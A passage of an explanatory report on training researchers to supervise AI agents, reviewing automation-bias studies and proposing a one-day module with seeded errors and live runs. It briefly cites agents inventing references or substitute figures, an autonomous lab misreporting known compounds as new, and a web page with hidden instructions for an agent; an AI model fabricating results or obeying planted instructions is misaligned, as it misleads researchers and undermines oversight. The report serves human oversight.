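An AI checker is most useful when it has the full record, is asked a specific question and must show its evidence. If the supervisor asks it to "list every step at which the number of pupils changed, with the line of code responsible", the supervisor can verify the answer in a couple of minutes. The answer to "Is this analysis sound?" is likely to be an opinion that is hard to check. The specific request would have led the supervisor to the 212 pupils, but the supervisor would still have had to decide whether they belonged in the analysis.

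## What training studies have found

A supervisor who knows that the pupil numbers need checking may still not check them, or may check them and miss the error. Researchers have been trying to train people to avoid both failures since the 1990s, mostly in studies of students using machines that gave advice. Some of the training worked, but usually on only one kind of error.

To distinguish better judgement from mere suspicion, researchers also need to measure how people respond to good recommendations, but the older experiments often omit this.

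### Warning people about the bias

The simplest training is to tell people about the problem. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a test of this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on a flight simulation with an imperfect computer aid. All of them knew that the gauges and map were always right. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against these instruments, and told another that they must. They told a third group that they must, and explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids and so miss problems and follow false directives.

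During the flights, the aid gave six false directives. Students told they could check the directives followed an average of 3.84 false ones, and those told they must check them followed 3.31. Students taught about the bias followed significantly fewer than either of the other groups, but still followed 2.59, or 43%. The drop from 3.84 to 2.59 is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for a briefing.

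The aid also failed to mention six events. Students missed 1.85 of these on average, and the briefing made no detectable difference. Neither working in pairs nor displaying the word "Verify" beside every directive reduced either kind of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise reported in the published version that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

In another study in the NASA report, Skitka asked 70 students which of two engines they would shut down if the computer reported a fault in one and the gauges showed a fault in the other. The students could see how reliable each source was, and they mostly followed the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. People in the simulator therefore probably followed false directives because they had not looked at the gauges.

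A false directive gives a person who knows about the bias a cue to check the gauges. Without that cue, the person can catch a missed event only by watching the gauges constantly while doing something else. If this explanation is right, warning supervisors about the bias might help when an agent asks for approval, but would do little about a step the agent never mentions, such as dropping 212 pupils.

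Skitka did not report how often the students who knew about the bias ignored correct directives, so some of the improvement could come from wariness of directives in general. But these students had little reason to guess, since a glance at the gauges would show whether a directive was correct.

Holding people accountable is another way to make them check. It reduced errors among students in an earlier experiment, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed it on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But they may already have been careful pilots, so this is weak evidence that an instructor could get others to do the same by making them feel accountable.

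Some warnings change how much people use an AI without any sign of better judgement. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short pieces with suggestions from an AI. Some of them first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the text by 20% on average.

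Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to those values, and the pieces had no right answers. Participants may have had a good reason to use more of their own words, but the experiment can't show that they became better at spotting bad suggestions.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared hearing about failures with experiencing them. They taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, which ran by itself until something broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students also had two small tasks to do at the same time.

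All the students first practised finding faults by hand and heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid caught all ten faults for one group but missed two for the other. After each 20-minute exercise, the experimenters told students how well they had detected the faults, so nobody could overlook the aid's failures.

All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. The second group also checked the instruments more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute rather than 14. This looks like a real improvement in noticing faults, since the students had to find this one in the readings.

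When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the gap had almost disappeared (22% and 18%). The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training. It is better to learn this in a simulation, where a missed fault harms nobody. People who use agents may also never learn it on the job, because they may never find out that they missed something.

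On the final fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had experienced missed alarms did no better than the rest. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern, in which students who had experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm.

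People seem to have learned to distrust the particular function that had failed. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because people should trust different parts of a system to different degrees, but it means that training has to include failures of every function.

Students who caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But checking wasn't always enough. About a fifth of those who accepted the diagnosis, only three or four people, had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They needed a different kind of help, because they had either misread the evidence or trusted the aid over it.

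The experiment had about a dozen students in each group, enough to detect a gap as wide as 80% to 18%, but it might easily have missed a modest effect on false diagnoses. It therefore doesn't show that practice with missed alarms has no effect on other errors.

Manzey also co-wrote *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review that concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This sounds more pessimistic than the experiments justify. Both the briefing and the practice substantially reduced one kind of error, although neither eliminated errors.

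### Teaching where a model is strong and weak

An instructor can teach people what a machine does well and badly instead of warning them that it can fail. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people the patterns that a model used to identify fake hotel reviews. The model was right 86% of the time. One pattern was that fake reviews often name the city, perhaps because someone who never stayed at the hotel has few specific places to mention.

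In the first experiment, 400 people took one of five short tutorials and another 80 took none. The tutorials offered written guidelines, ten example reviews with the model's most important words highlighted, or both. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model. People who took a tutorial scored about 60%. All five tutorial groups did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

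Participants' opinions of the tutorials were much more favourable. About 74% called theirs useful, rising to 90% for the tutorial that combined guidelines with examples, although that tutorial had no significant effect and two others did. Scores did not differ significantly between the five tutorials, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much each one had helped.

In a second experiment, 480 people took the combined tutorial, and most then had live help from the model. This raised accuracy to a little over 70%. Many of them could see the model's verdict on each review, so they could have scored about 86% by accepting every verdict.

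The tutorials may have helped people spot fake reviews, but they did not teach them when to rely on the model. The model happened to be right on all ten examples, so the tutorials could hardly have taught people its weaknesses. Interviews showed that several people had memorised words such as "Chicago" without understanding why they mattered.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people directly when to rely on an AI. Their software searched earlier decisions for types of case where people had relied on an AI too much or too little. A language model then described each type in words, such as driving on a clear highway at night.

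Each type became a short lesson. The trainee answered an example and found out whether their answer and the AI's were right. They then saw the general rule, how accurate people and the AI were on such cases, and more examples. At the end, they repeated any lesson they had got wrong.

The team tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, groups of 50 people judged whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In the other, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

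| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, on-screen recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People also chose the AI's answer more often (for 25.5% of the images rather than 16.5%), so they didn't just become warier. On average, they scored higher than either the AI or a person working alone. This is about the best evidence from these experiments that training can improve people's judgement of when to rely on an AI.

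It is less clear that the rules caused the gain. Mozannar and colleagues also tested simpler lessons, in which people practised on hard cases chosen by another method but got no written rules. That group scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than the score of the group with no lessons. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain may have come from practising with feedback.

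The lessons had no effect on the exam questions, where the AI scored about 20 points higher than people working alone, and people who used it already scored slightly higher than the AI. Lessons about when to rely on an AI probably help most when the person and the AI are about equally good but make different mistakes.

Good delegation also depends on people knowing their own abilities, which they often judge badly. The traffic-light lessons addressed this a little by giving trainees feedback on their own answers and showing how accurate people were on each type of image. But the accuracy figures were averages, which could mislead someone unusually good or bad at the task. The final scores don't show whether trainees had learned more about the AI or about themselves.

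### Changing the tool instead

Designers can also change what people see when they make a decision, so they don't have to remember a lesson. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by displaying their rules' recommendations on the screen. On the traffic-light task, people who saw only the recommendations did about as well as people who only had lessons. On the exam questions, people who saw only the recommendations scored five points lower than people who had neither, but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for multiple tests.

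Combining the two methods was no better. On the traffic lights, trainees who also saw recommendations chose the AI's answer for 66.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for trainees who didn't, but their accuracy was slightly lower. The recommendations made people rely on the AI more but did not improve their judgment about when to rely on it.

In their summary of earlier research, Gao and colleagues conclude that explanations of an AI's advice do not reduce over-reliance on their own, and can increase it by making people trust the AI more. People have to think about an explanation to benefit from it. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that "cognitive forcing functions" reduced over-reliance. These features make people stop and think before they accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer before they see the AI's.

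Having people answer before they see the AI's advice does not by itself stop them from accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used this order in experiments with doctors and members of the public. The doctors still accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times.

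Srinivasan and Thomason therefore built assistants that adapted to the user's trust, which people rated from 0 to 10 after each of 30 questions. If someone's trust fell below 5, the assistant explained why its answer was right. If it rose above 8, the assistant gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. In one test, a small language model, Llama 3.1, helped people answer science questions, with 30 people in each group.

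| When trust was very low or very high | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Final answers that were correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Accuracy rose by more than nine points, so people made fewer errors overall rather than exchanging one kind for the other. Tests with doctors and a simulated assistant showed effects in the same direction. Explanations helped less when they appeared with every question, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance, although it gave people no new information. When trust was low, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

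An assistant like this would be hard to build for everyday work. The participants reported their trust after every question, and the researchers' best estimate of trust from behaviour had a correlation of only about 0.5 with those reports. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which someone delegating a data analysis rarely does. The assistant gave arguments for its own answer whenever trust was low, even if the user had good reason to doubt that answer.

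Showing the AI's confidence is simpler, but it can make people's decisions worse if the confidence is misplaced. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right half the time. People answered each puzzle, saw the AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change theirs. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence matched its correctness (confident and right, or unsure and wrong), but by only 2 points where it didn't.

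People tended to follow the label because they couldn't tell when it was misleading. They accepted wrong answers labeled high-confidence and rejected right ones labeled low-confidence. The gain of 20 points is probably close to the best case, because on those puzzles the label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Current agents' confidence separates them much less well, so displaying it would probably help their supervisors less.

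### What carries over to agents

No published trial seems to have trained people to supervise agents that take actions, then measured whether they got better at it. The closest studies either observe supervisors who have had no special training or test a new interface.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that was easy to miss. Participants were often very confident when they had missed a hidden defect. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, while others had the evidence and misread it. Training would have to address these problems differently, since telling people to check more would not help someone who misreads the result.

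In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people looking for errors in the work of an agent that uses a computer. With an ordinary list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had important effects. The team then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. That extra confidence could lead a supervisor to stop checking too early.

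The life-support experiment is probably the best older guide to supervising agents, because its students had other things to do while they watched a system that ran by itself, and had to step in when something went wrong. It suggests that supervisors need to experience failures as well as hear about them, and that practice with one kind of failure will not prepare them for others. For example, a researcher who has caught an agent inventing references may check references carefully but still never count the pupils.

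This is a bigger problem with agents than it was with the life-support aid, which could fail in only a few ways. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, or every way it might fail, because its makers designed it to be flexible. An instructor can cover the common kinds of failure, but the life-support results give some reason to doubt that this would help people notice unfamiliar kinds. Whether it would is perhaps the most important thing for a trial to test.

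Detailed rules about where an AI is strong and weak may be harder to transfer to agents. Mozannar and colleagues used a fixed model and a task that took people about six seconds, so they could collect enough decisions to find patterns. An agent's job may take an hour and never recur in the same form, and an update can change what the agent does well. Rules might still be practical for short tasks that a laboratory repeats every day.

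Most of the successful training also gave people prompt, reliable feedback on whether they had missed a fault or misjudged a photograph. In ordinary work with an agent, people may discover a mistake months later or not at all, so using agents for a long time may not teach them the same lessons.

There is even less evidence about work that isn't simply right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. The tasks in the experiments on alarms, photographs and puzzles all had right answers, so those experiments can't show whether training would help the analysts who adopted their agent's preferences in the farming trial. The writing experiment is more relevant and suggests that a warning might make such analysts defer less, though it would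 not necessarily make them explain to the board that another choice was reasonable.

Training can't fix some problems with agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists several, including users who can't tell what an agent has already done, problems that become visible only when it is too late to stop the action, and attempts to stop an agent that fail to restore human control. The students in the life-support simulation could check any reading whenever they wanted, and a correct repair took 60 seconds. But even a well-trained supervisor can't check what an agent did if it kept no record, or step in to correct it if it can't be stopped halfway.

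## Building a training module on agent risks

Research groups have no tested course in supervising agents that they can copy, so even a group that can inspect and stop its agents has to build its own course from the most closely related evidence. It can list the decisions its members make, collect agent failures from its own field, turn them into exercises with feedback, and repeat the work when the agent changes.

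### Decisions first, then failures

A course on AI risks is more useful if it starts with the decisions people have to make, because it can easily become a list of things to worry about. In the group that studies exam scores, people decide which tasks to give the agent, what it may access or change, whether to accept a finished analysis, when to interrupt a run, and which debatable choices to tell readers about.

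*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) has a similar list for programming students. When an agent has changed their code, students should be able to explain the intended change, justify the agent's permissions, inspect what it altered, interpret the tests, identify side effects and describe how to recover. An instructor can watch a student do each of these, which isn't true of a learning goal like "understands the limits of AI".

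Skilled people can miss a risk because they are checking for the wrong thing. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes a class on agent "skills", bundles of instructions and scripts that users install to equip an agent for a task. The students were already competent code reviewers, but if a skill's script looked clean, they usually assumed the whole skill was safe and didn't ask what installing it would authorise the agent to do. Similarly, a statistician could check every line of a regression and never ask why the agent has access to the schools' email addresses.

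The group can then ask its members for mistakes their agents have made, along with the request, the files and the trace. People remember few failures unprompted, so it helps to show them a catalogue of common ones first. For each case, the organiser notes the first visible sign of trouble, where it appeared and what harm the mistake caused. If there was no visible sign, the case is more useful as a reason to change the agent's permissions than as an exercise.

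Published failures can fill gaps in a module's examples. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of newly made compounds. Later analysis showed that many were known materials, which the laboratory had misread as new because it assumed their atoms were arranged in a more orderly way than they were. The robots had worked properly, but the automated fitting of the X-ray data was below the standard an expert would accept, and one compound had leaked from the training data. A chemistry group could give trainees an X-ray pattern and the agent's proposed structure, then ask which known material might explain the same pattern.

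Most of the examples a group collects itself will probably be of agents making mistakes on their own. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) also covers outsiders who manipulate an agent and tools that malfunction. The organiser could add an example of each, such as a web page with hidden instructions for the agent and a database that returns half the records without an error message. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real incidents support, which stops the list from growing indefinitely.

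### A one-day module

The following module is an untested illustration for about 12 researchers who use an agent to analyse data. A seeded error is a mistake that the organiser has planted.

| Time | Exercise | What it teaches | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30–11:00 | Predict the agent's success on 24 tasks | Which tasks to hand over | Results after every eight tasks, sorted by type |
| 11:15–13:00 | Inspect 14 finished analyses, four with a seeded error | How to tell good work from bad | After each of the first six, then at the end |
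| 14:00–14:45 | Make three open choices before reading the agent's | How much the agent sways them | The class's choices, and the result under each option |
| 15:00–16:30 | Supervise two live runs, one of which goes wrong | When to step in and when to leave the agent alone | A timeline of each run |
| 16:30–17:00 | Rewrite the group's rules for using agents | How to apply the day to current projects | Comments from colleagues |

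**Predicting success.** The 24 tasks are split evenly among cleaning files, fitting models, searching the literature and reading numbers from published charts. The organiser has already run the agent on all of them and graded the results. Trainees see only the request and the files for each task. They write down how likely they think it is that the agent succeeded, and say whether they would delegate the task, delegate it with a check or do it themselves.

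Asking trainees both how reliable they think the agent is and whether they would delegate to it is useful. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways feedback can fail: a person's stated belief doesn't move, it moves too little, or it moves but their reliance stays the same. If a trainee watches the agent fail four times and still gives it a 90% chance of reading charts correctly, they have misjudged the agent. A trainee who lowers the estimate to 40% but would still delegate without a check needs help with the decision.

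Some evidence suggests that people can learn from this kind of practice. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answers adjusted how much they relied on a model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. Everyday work seldom provides such answers, so it is worth spending a morning on tasks where the organiser knows them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) uses a similar exercise, in which people judge whether an AI is right and find out immediately.

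The exercise is too short to measure how well calibrated each trainee is, which often takes 100 trials or more, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026). The agent's results also vary by chance. An agent that succeeds on 80% of chart tasks in the long run will get three or fewer out of six right about 10% of the time. Where grading is quick, the organiser can run each task several times and show trainees the success rate.

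To practice inspecting finished work, trainees review analyses that each come with the original request, the data, a one-page report, the script and a log. They have about six minutes to accept, change or reject each analysis, and must point to their evidence. Three of the first six analyses contain an error, as does one of the next eight. Trainees don't know how many errors to expect.

The reports should look finished, because polish seems to reduce scrutiny. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude, its AI model, produced polished outputs with other conversations. People clarified their goals 14.7 percentage points more often in the polished ones, but they examined the result less critically on all three measures. The drops were smaller than the gains, at 3.1 points for one measure, and people may use the two kinds of conversation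 for different work.

To find out whether trainees reacted to the error itself, the organiser can prepare a sound and a flawed version of the same analysis and give each to half the class. If both halves reject the analysis equally often, something other than the error probably caused the rejections. This requires the organiser to write eight seeded errors, although each trainee still sees four.

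Trainees will probably miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted by AI. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and did about equally badly on false statements and missing information. The module should therefore include both kinds of error, such as a wrong average and a report that never mentions the 212 pupils.

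For each missed error, the organiser shows the trainee where it first became visible and the quickest check that would have found it. Trainees who never opened the file need to develop a habit of checking, while those who misread it need more practice with the method.

Trainees get three decisions with no single right answer, such as whether a pupil who attended two tutoring sessions counts as tutored. For each one, they write down their choice, their reason and what would change their mind. Only then do they read the agent's recommendation and make a final decision. The organiser has instructed the agent to argue for one option with half the class and for the other with the rest.

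If the agent had no influence, the two halves would tend to make similar choices. Twelve people making three choices each give only 36 decisions, so chance could produce a noticeable gap. But each trainee can see whether they switched and whether their final reason repeats the agent's argument. The trainees then run the analysis under both definitions. If tutoring raises scores by four points under one definition and one point under the other, they write a sentence reporting both results.

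This exercise and the seeded errors both involve some deception. The organiser should say at the start of the day that some material contains planted errors and arguments, and should reveal all of them by the end.

**Supervising live runs.** Before each run, trainees write what Foster calls a "trust contract" in *Human-AI Workflows*, a lecture for a University of Chicago course on AI agents for science. According to the lecture, the contract covers which actions the agent may take, how much damage it could do, how to reverse its work, when it must pause and notify someone, and what it must record.

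The agent then works for about 35 minutes while trainees also read and summarise a short article, since people check automation less when they have something else to do. Nothing is wrong in one run, but in the other the organiser has removed a school's data file mentioned in the request. The agent should stop and ask, but it might carry on without the school or invent substitute figures.

Suppose the trace shows the agent inventing figures at minute 8, and a trainee stops it at minute 21. The timeline shows the 13-minute delay, what the agent built on the invented figures, and which log entry revealed the problem. For the sound run, the timeline shows every unnecessary interruption. A trainee who stopped both runs at minute 5 acted early, but hasn't shown any ability to tell a faulty run from a sound one.

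### How many errors to seed

If one analysis in twenty contains an error, the exercise may resemble real work, but trainees will get almost no practice and may miss the only error. Putting errors in half of the analyses gives them plenty of practice but may teach them to suspect everything.

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people searching for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer "nothing there" (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably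 change. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower. On the available evidence, the shift was no smaller among professionals.

Practice with feedback can move people's threshold for flagging rare problems back down. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had 290 people look for cancerous cells in images of blood. One image in three came with feedback. The experimenters varied the share of these images that showed cancer, but kept it at 20% in the rest. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancer, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. When half did, they missed fewer but mistakenly flagged more healthy cells.

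The share of seeded errors therefore affects how suspicious trainees become. Some extra suspicion is sensible if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a fraction p of the agent's real work is flawed, and accepting a flawed piece does R times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Signal detection theory gives the share of flawed work, q, that would call for the same threshold in an exercise where both mistakes count equally:

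q / (1 − q) = R × p / (1 − p)

| Share of real work that is flawed | Seed this share if a miss is 3 times as harmful | Seed this share if a miss is 10 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% |

Seeding errors in half the analyses would suit a group whose agent gets 10% of its work wrong, if a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. For low-stakes work, that many errors would make people too suspicious. The formula is only a starting point, because it assumes that trainees adapt perfectly to what they see in training and keep the same threshold afterwards. They probably won't keep it for long once they return to work where errors are rare.

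This is why the example module has two parts. The first six analyses give trainees practice at recognising errors, and the next eight show them how easy it is to relax when most of the work is sound. The organiser withholds the answers to those eight until the end because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" when people got feedback after every item. Such feedback may keep reminding them how rare the targets are. Feedback at the end of a block may avoid this problem, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

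Rare errors are easier to practise over weeks than in a day. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T in displays of Ls, only 10% of which contained one. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always had a T, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the rare Ts without increasing false alarms.

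In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays contained one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Searching for letters is very different from analyzing data, but the result fits the life-support experiment, so the seeded errors should cover every kind of failure the group cares about.

A T is also unmistakable once someone looks at it, but a rule for removing outliers can be debatable. With agents, extra practice may well produce more false alarms, as bursts of frequent targets did in an older experiment described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

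Airports already use a similar method, called Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. A research group could occasionally plant an error in an agent's report, provided that someone keeps a list of the planted errors and removes them before anyone uses the results.

A second reader may work just as well as inserted test cases. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test images into the workload did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each image. But a majority vote can fail when errors are rare, because everyone becomes less suspicious in the same way. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average, and majorities of seven people missed more. It is safer to take a closer look whenever one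 person objects.

### Sound work, familiar cases and live agents

The set should include sound analyses, because otherwise a trainee could get full marks by rejecting everything. Some of the sound ones should look odd at first. For example, the agent might remove 40 pupils because they appear twice in the file, and say so in its report. Trainees who reject this need to learn to verify a suspicion before acting on it. The flawed analyses shouldn't have worse formatting or more hesitant prose, or trainees will learn to spot the organiser's habits instead of the flaws.

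Most cases should come from the trainees' own field, because many serious errors are visible only to someone who knows what the result should look like. These cases are also closer to the trainees' usual work. Generic cases are easier to make and share, and they help when people from several fields train together. A reasonable mixture would be ten analyses from the trainees' field and four from elsewhere. Trainees can use the unfamiliar ones to practise general checks such as counting records.

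Recorded runs show every trainee the same fault at the same moment, and the organiser knows exactly where it is. But a recording can't respond to a new instruction, so trainees can practise noticing a fault and stopping the agent, but not redirecting it or repairing the damage. A live agent can respond, but it may handle the trap correctly. The organiser should therefore test the trap several times beforehand and keep a recording of a failed run as a backup.

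The sources don't report a tested interval for repeating the training, so it makes more sense to base the timing on changes in the agent. When the model, its tools or its permissions change, the organiser can rerun the 24 tasks and tell everyone which results changed. If the agent has become much more or less reliable at one type of task, people can repeat that part of the prediction exercise. With six tasks of each type, a change of one success is weak evidence that reliability has changed.

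The organiser should also check whether the new version still makes the seeded mistakes. If a case takes few resources to run, the organiser can reasonably require 14 clean runs in a row before retiring it. An agent that still failed one time in five would have only about a 4% chance of achieving that.

### How modules go wrong

In the life-support experiment, most people who had only heard about failures missed the first one, so a talk that lists warnings is probably not enough, though it is the easiest module to produce. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* argues that students who never catch an agent in a confident mistake learn "deference" instead of verification. It recommends deliberately planted defects, simulations in which trusting an AI co-worker too much has visible consequences, and a discussion afterwards. It also recommends requiring the agent to show its intermediate results so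 that its work is easier to check.

Modules also go out of date. A course that focuses on invented references may leave people checking references and little else, even after their agent stops inventing them. Mirończuk argues that guidance should go beyond currently prominent failures and teach principles that hold for any model. Researchers can ask which decisions they delegated, how they evaluated the output, which claims it affected, and whether they could defend those claims without citing the model as the reason. These questions would still be useful after a model update, but trainees need specific cases to practise them on.

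A subtler problem is that people leave the training feeling more competent without having become so. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a good reason to distrust feedback forms as a measure of what trainees have learned.

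*Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) found a similar mismatch after two courses that used AI. In one, 11 students rated themselves much better at evaluating AI-generated code and explanations. Yet among 19 students who completed a scale labelled "Evaluation", the average score went from 15.79 to 15.68. The groups were small and the two measures may not capture the same ability, so the students may still have learned something. But the results show that a course's apparent success can depend heavily on which question the instructor asks.

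### Courses and frameworks that already exist

Anthropic's AI Fluency course is probably the easiest to adopt. Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency* page lists it as free, with a final assessment, a badge and 14 lessons that take about four hours. It teaches four skills. UT Austin's *The AI Fluency Framework* defines delegation as setting goals and deciding "whether, when, and how to engage with AI". Description means explaining those goals to the AI, discernment means judging its outputs and behaviour accurately, and diligence means taking responsibility for the work.

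*The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) includes a mode called "agency", in which people configure an AI to perform future tasks independently. The lesson titles Anthropic lists for its course refer to planning, prompting and evaluating outputs, but not to monitoring or stopping an agent. A group could take the course beforehand and spend its own training day on inspection and live runs. Anthropic also has a companion course for teachers, with lessons on designing assignments and assessing the four skills.

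Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) studies how people use Claude. It doesn't compare people who took the course with similar people who didn't, so it can't show whether the course works.

Foster's lecture is closer to what scientists need. Besides trust contracts, it covers limits on how many steps an agent may take before a person checks in, and students analyse cases of automation bias in laboratory systems. In one of its suggestions, which would suit the exercise on open choices, the agent presents two plausible options before a person approves a step, with its confidence in each and the expected benefit. This would at least show the user that there is a choice.

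*Educating the Agentic Engineer* proposes four stages for a whole degree. Students first solve problems mostly on their own, then review an AI's work on small tasks, then supervise an agent through several steps, and finally run teams of agents. They move on only after showing they can check the work at their current stage. The proposal draws on research from several fields, but nobody has tested it as a programme.

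Ferreira da Silva and colleagues set priorities for laboratories in which AI plans and runs experiments. They call for modular courses, virtual laboratories for practice, and assessments of whether people's trust in AI is well calibrated. Their two-year plan includes two education targets. A national consortium is due in the first year, and virtual laboratories with assessments of how people work with AI are due in the second. They rate both targets as "open", so a research group has nothing to borrow yet.

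The framework by Khoo and colleagues is designed to help an organisation match risks to technical controls. Its draft register supports each risk with a real example or a study, so it is a good source of cases for training, but filling it in doesn't give people practice at noticing faults.

Evaluations of courses have mostly measured something other than supervision.

| Course | What the evaluation measured | Result |
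|---|---|---|
| Class on auditing agent skills | Confidence of 11 volunteers in applying the audit method | Rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5 |
| AI literacy course for researchers | Confidence and skills ratings from about 27 students | Confidence rose, by less where students began more confident |
| Database course built around AI mistakes | Test of database knowledge | Rose from 4.25 to 6.83 out of 7 |

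*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* explicitly treats its ratings as a measure of confidence rather than learning. The students' written answers are more encouraging than the ratings, since they shifted from reviewing code towards asking what the students would authorise. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) also relies on ratings. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) tested 13 students before and after the course, but used the same seven multiple-choice questions each time. The questions were about databases, so a student could get all seven right and still accept an agent's faulty query.

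## Testing whether a trainee has learned to judge

To find out whether trainees have become better at supervising agents, an instructor has to give them agent work of known quality and record how they handle it, including the work that is sound. The instructor can't judge this from a rise in confidence or in marks on a database quiz.

### Why self-ratings are not enough

People's ratings of their own skill appear to be a poor substitute for a test. In a review published in September 2026, Verí looked for studies in which the same people had rated their own AI literacy and taken a test with right and wrong answers. Verí pooled three correlations and got r = .055, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which means self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores.

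The evidence behind this figure is thin. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire. The largest supplied 77% of the weight, and its reported correlation and p-value don't fit its sample size. The 95% interval runs from −.047 to .156, and even a correlation at the top of that range would be far too weak a basis for deciding who can supervise an agent alone.

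Questionnaires are a reasonable way to find out how confident people feel, and some predict behaviour. Verí describes a questionnaire on critical thinking with AI whose high scorers were also more accurate in a fact-checking task. A knowledge test is more objective than a self-rating, but someone can know how language models work and still give an agent far too much access. Verí therefore separates four domains and proposes a test for each.

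| Domain | What it covers | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
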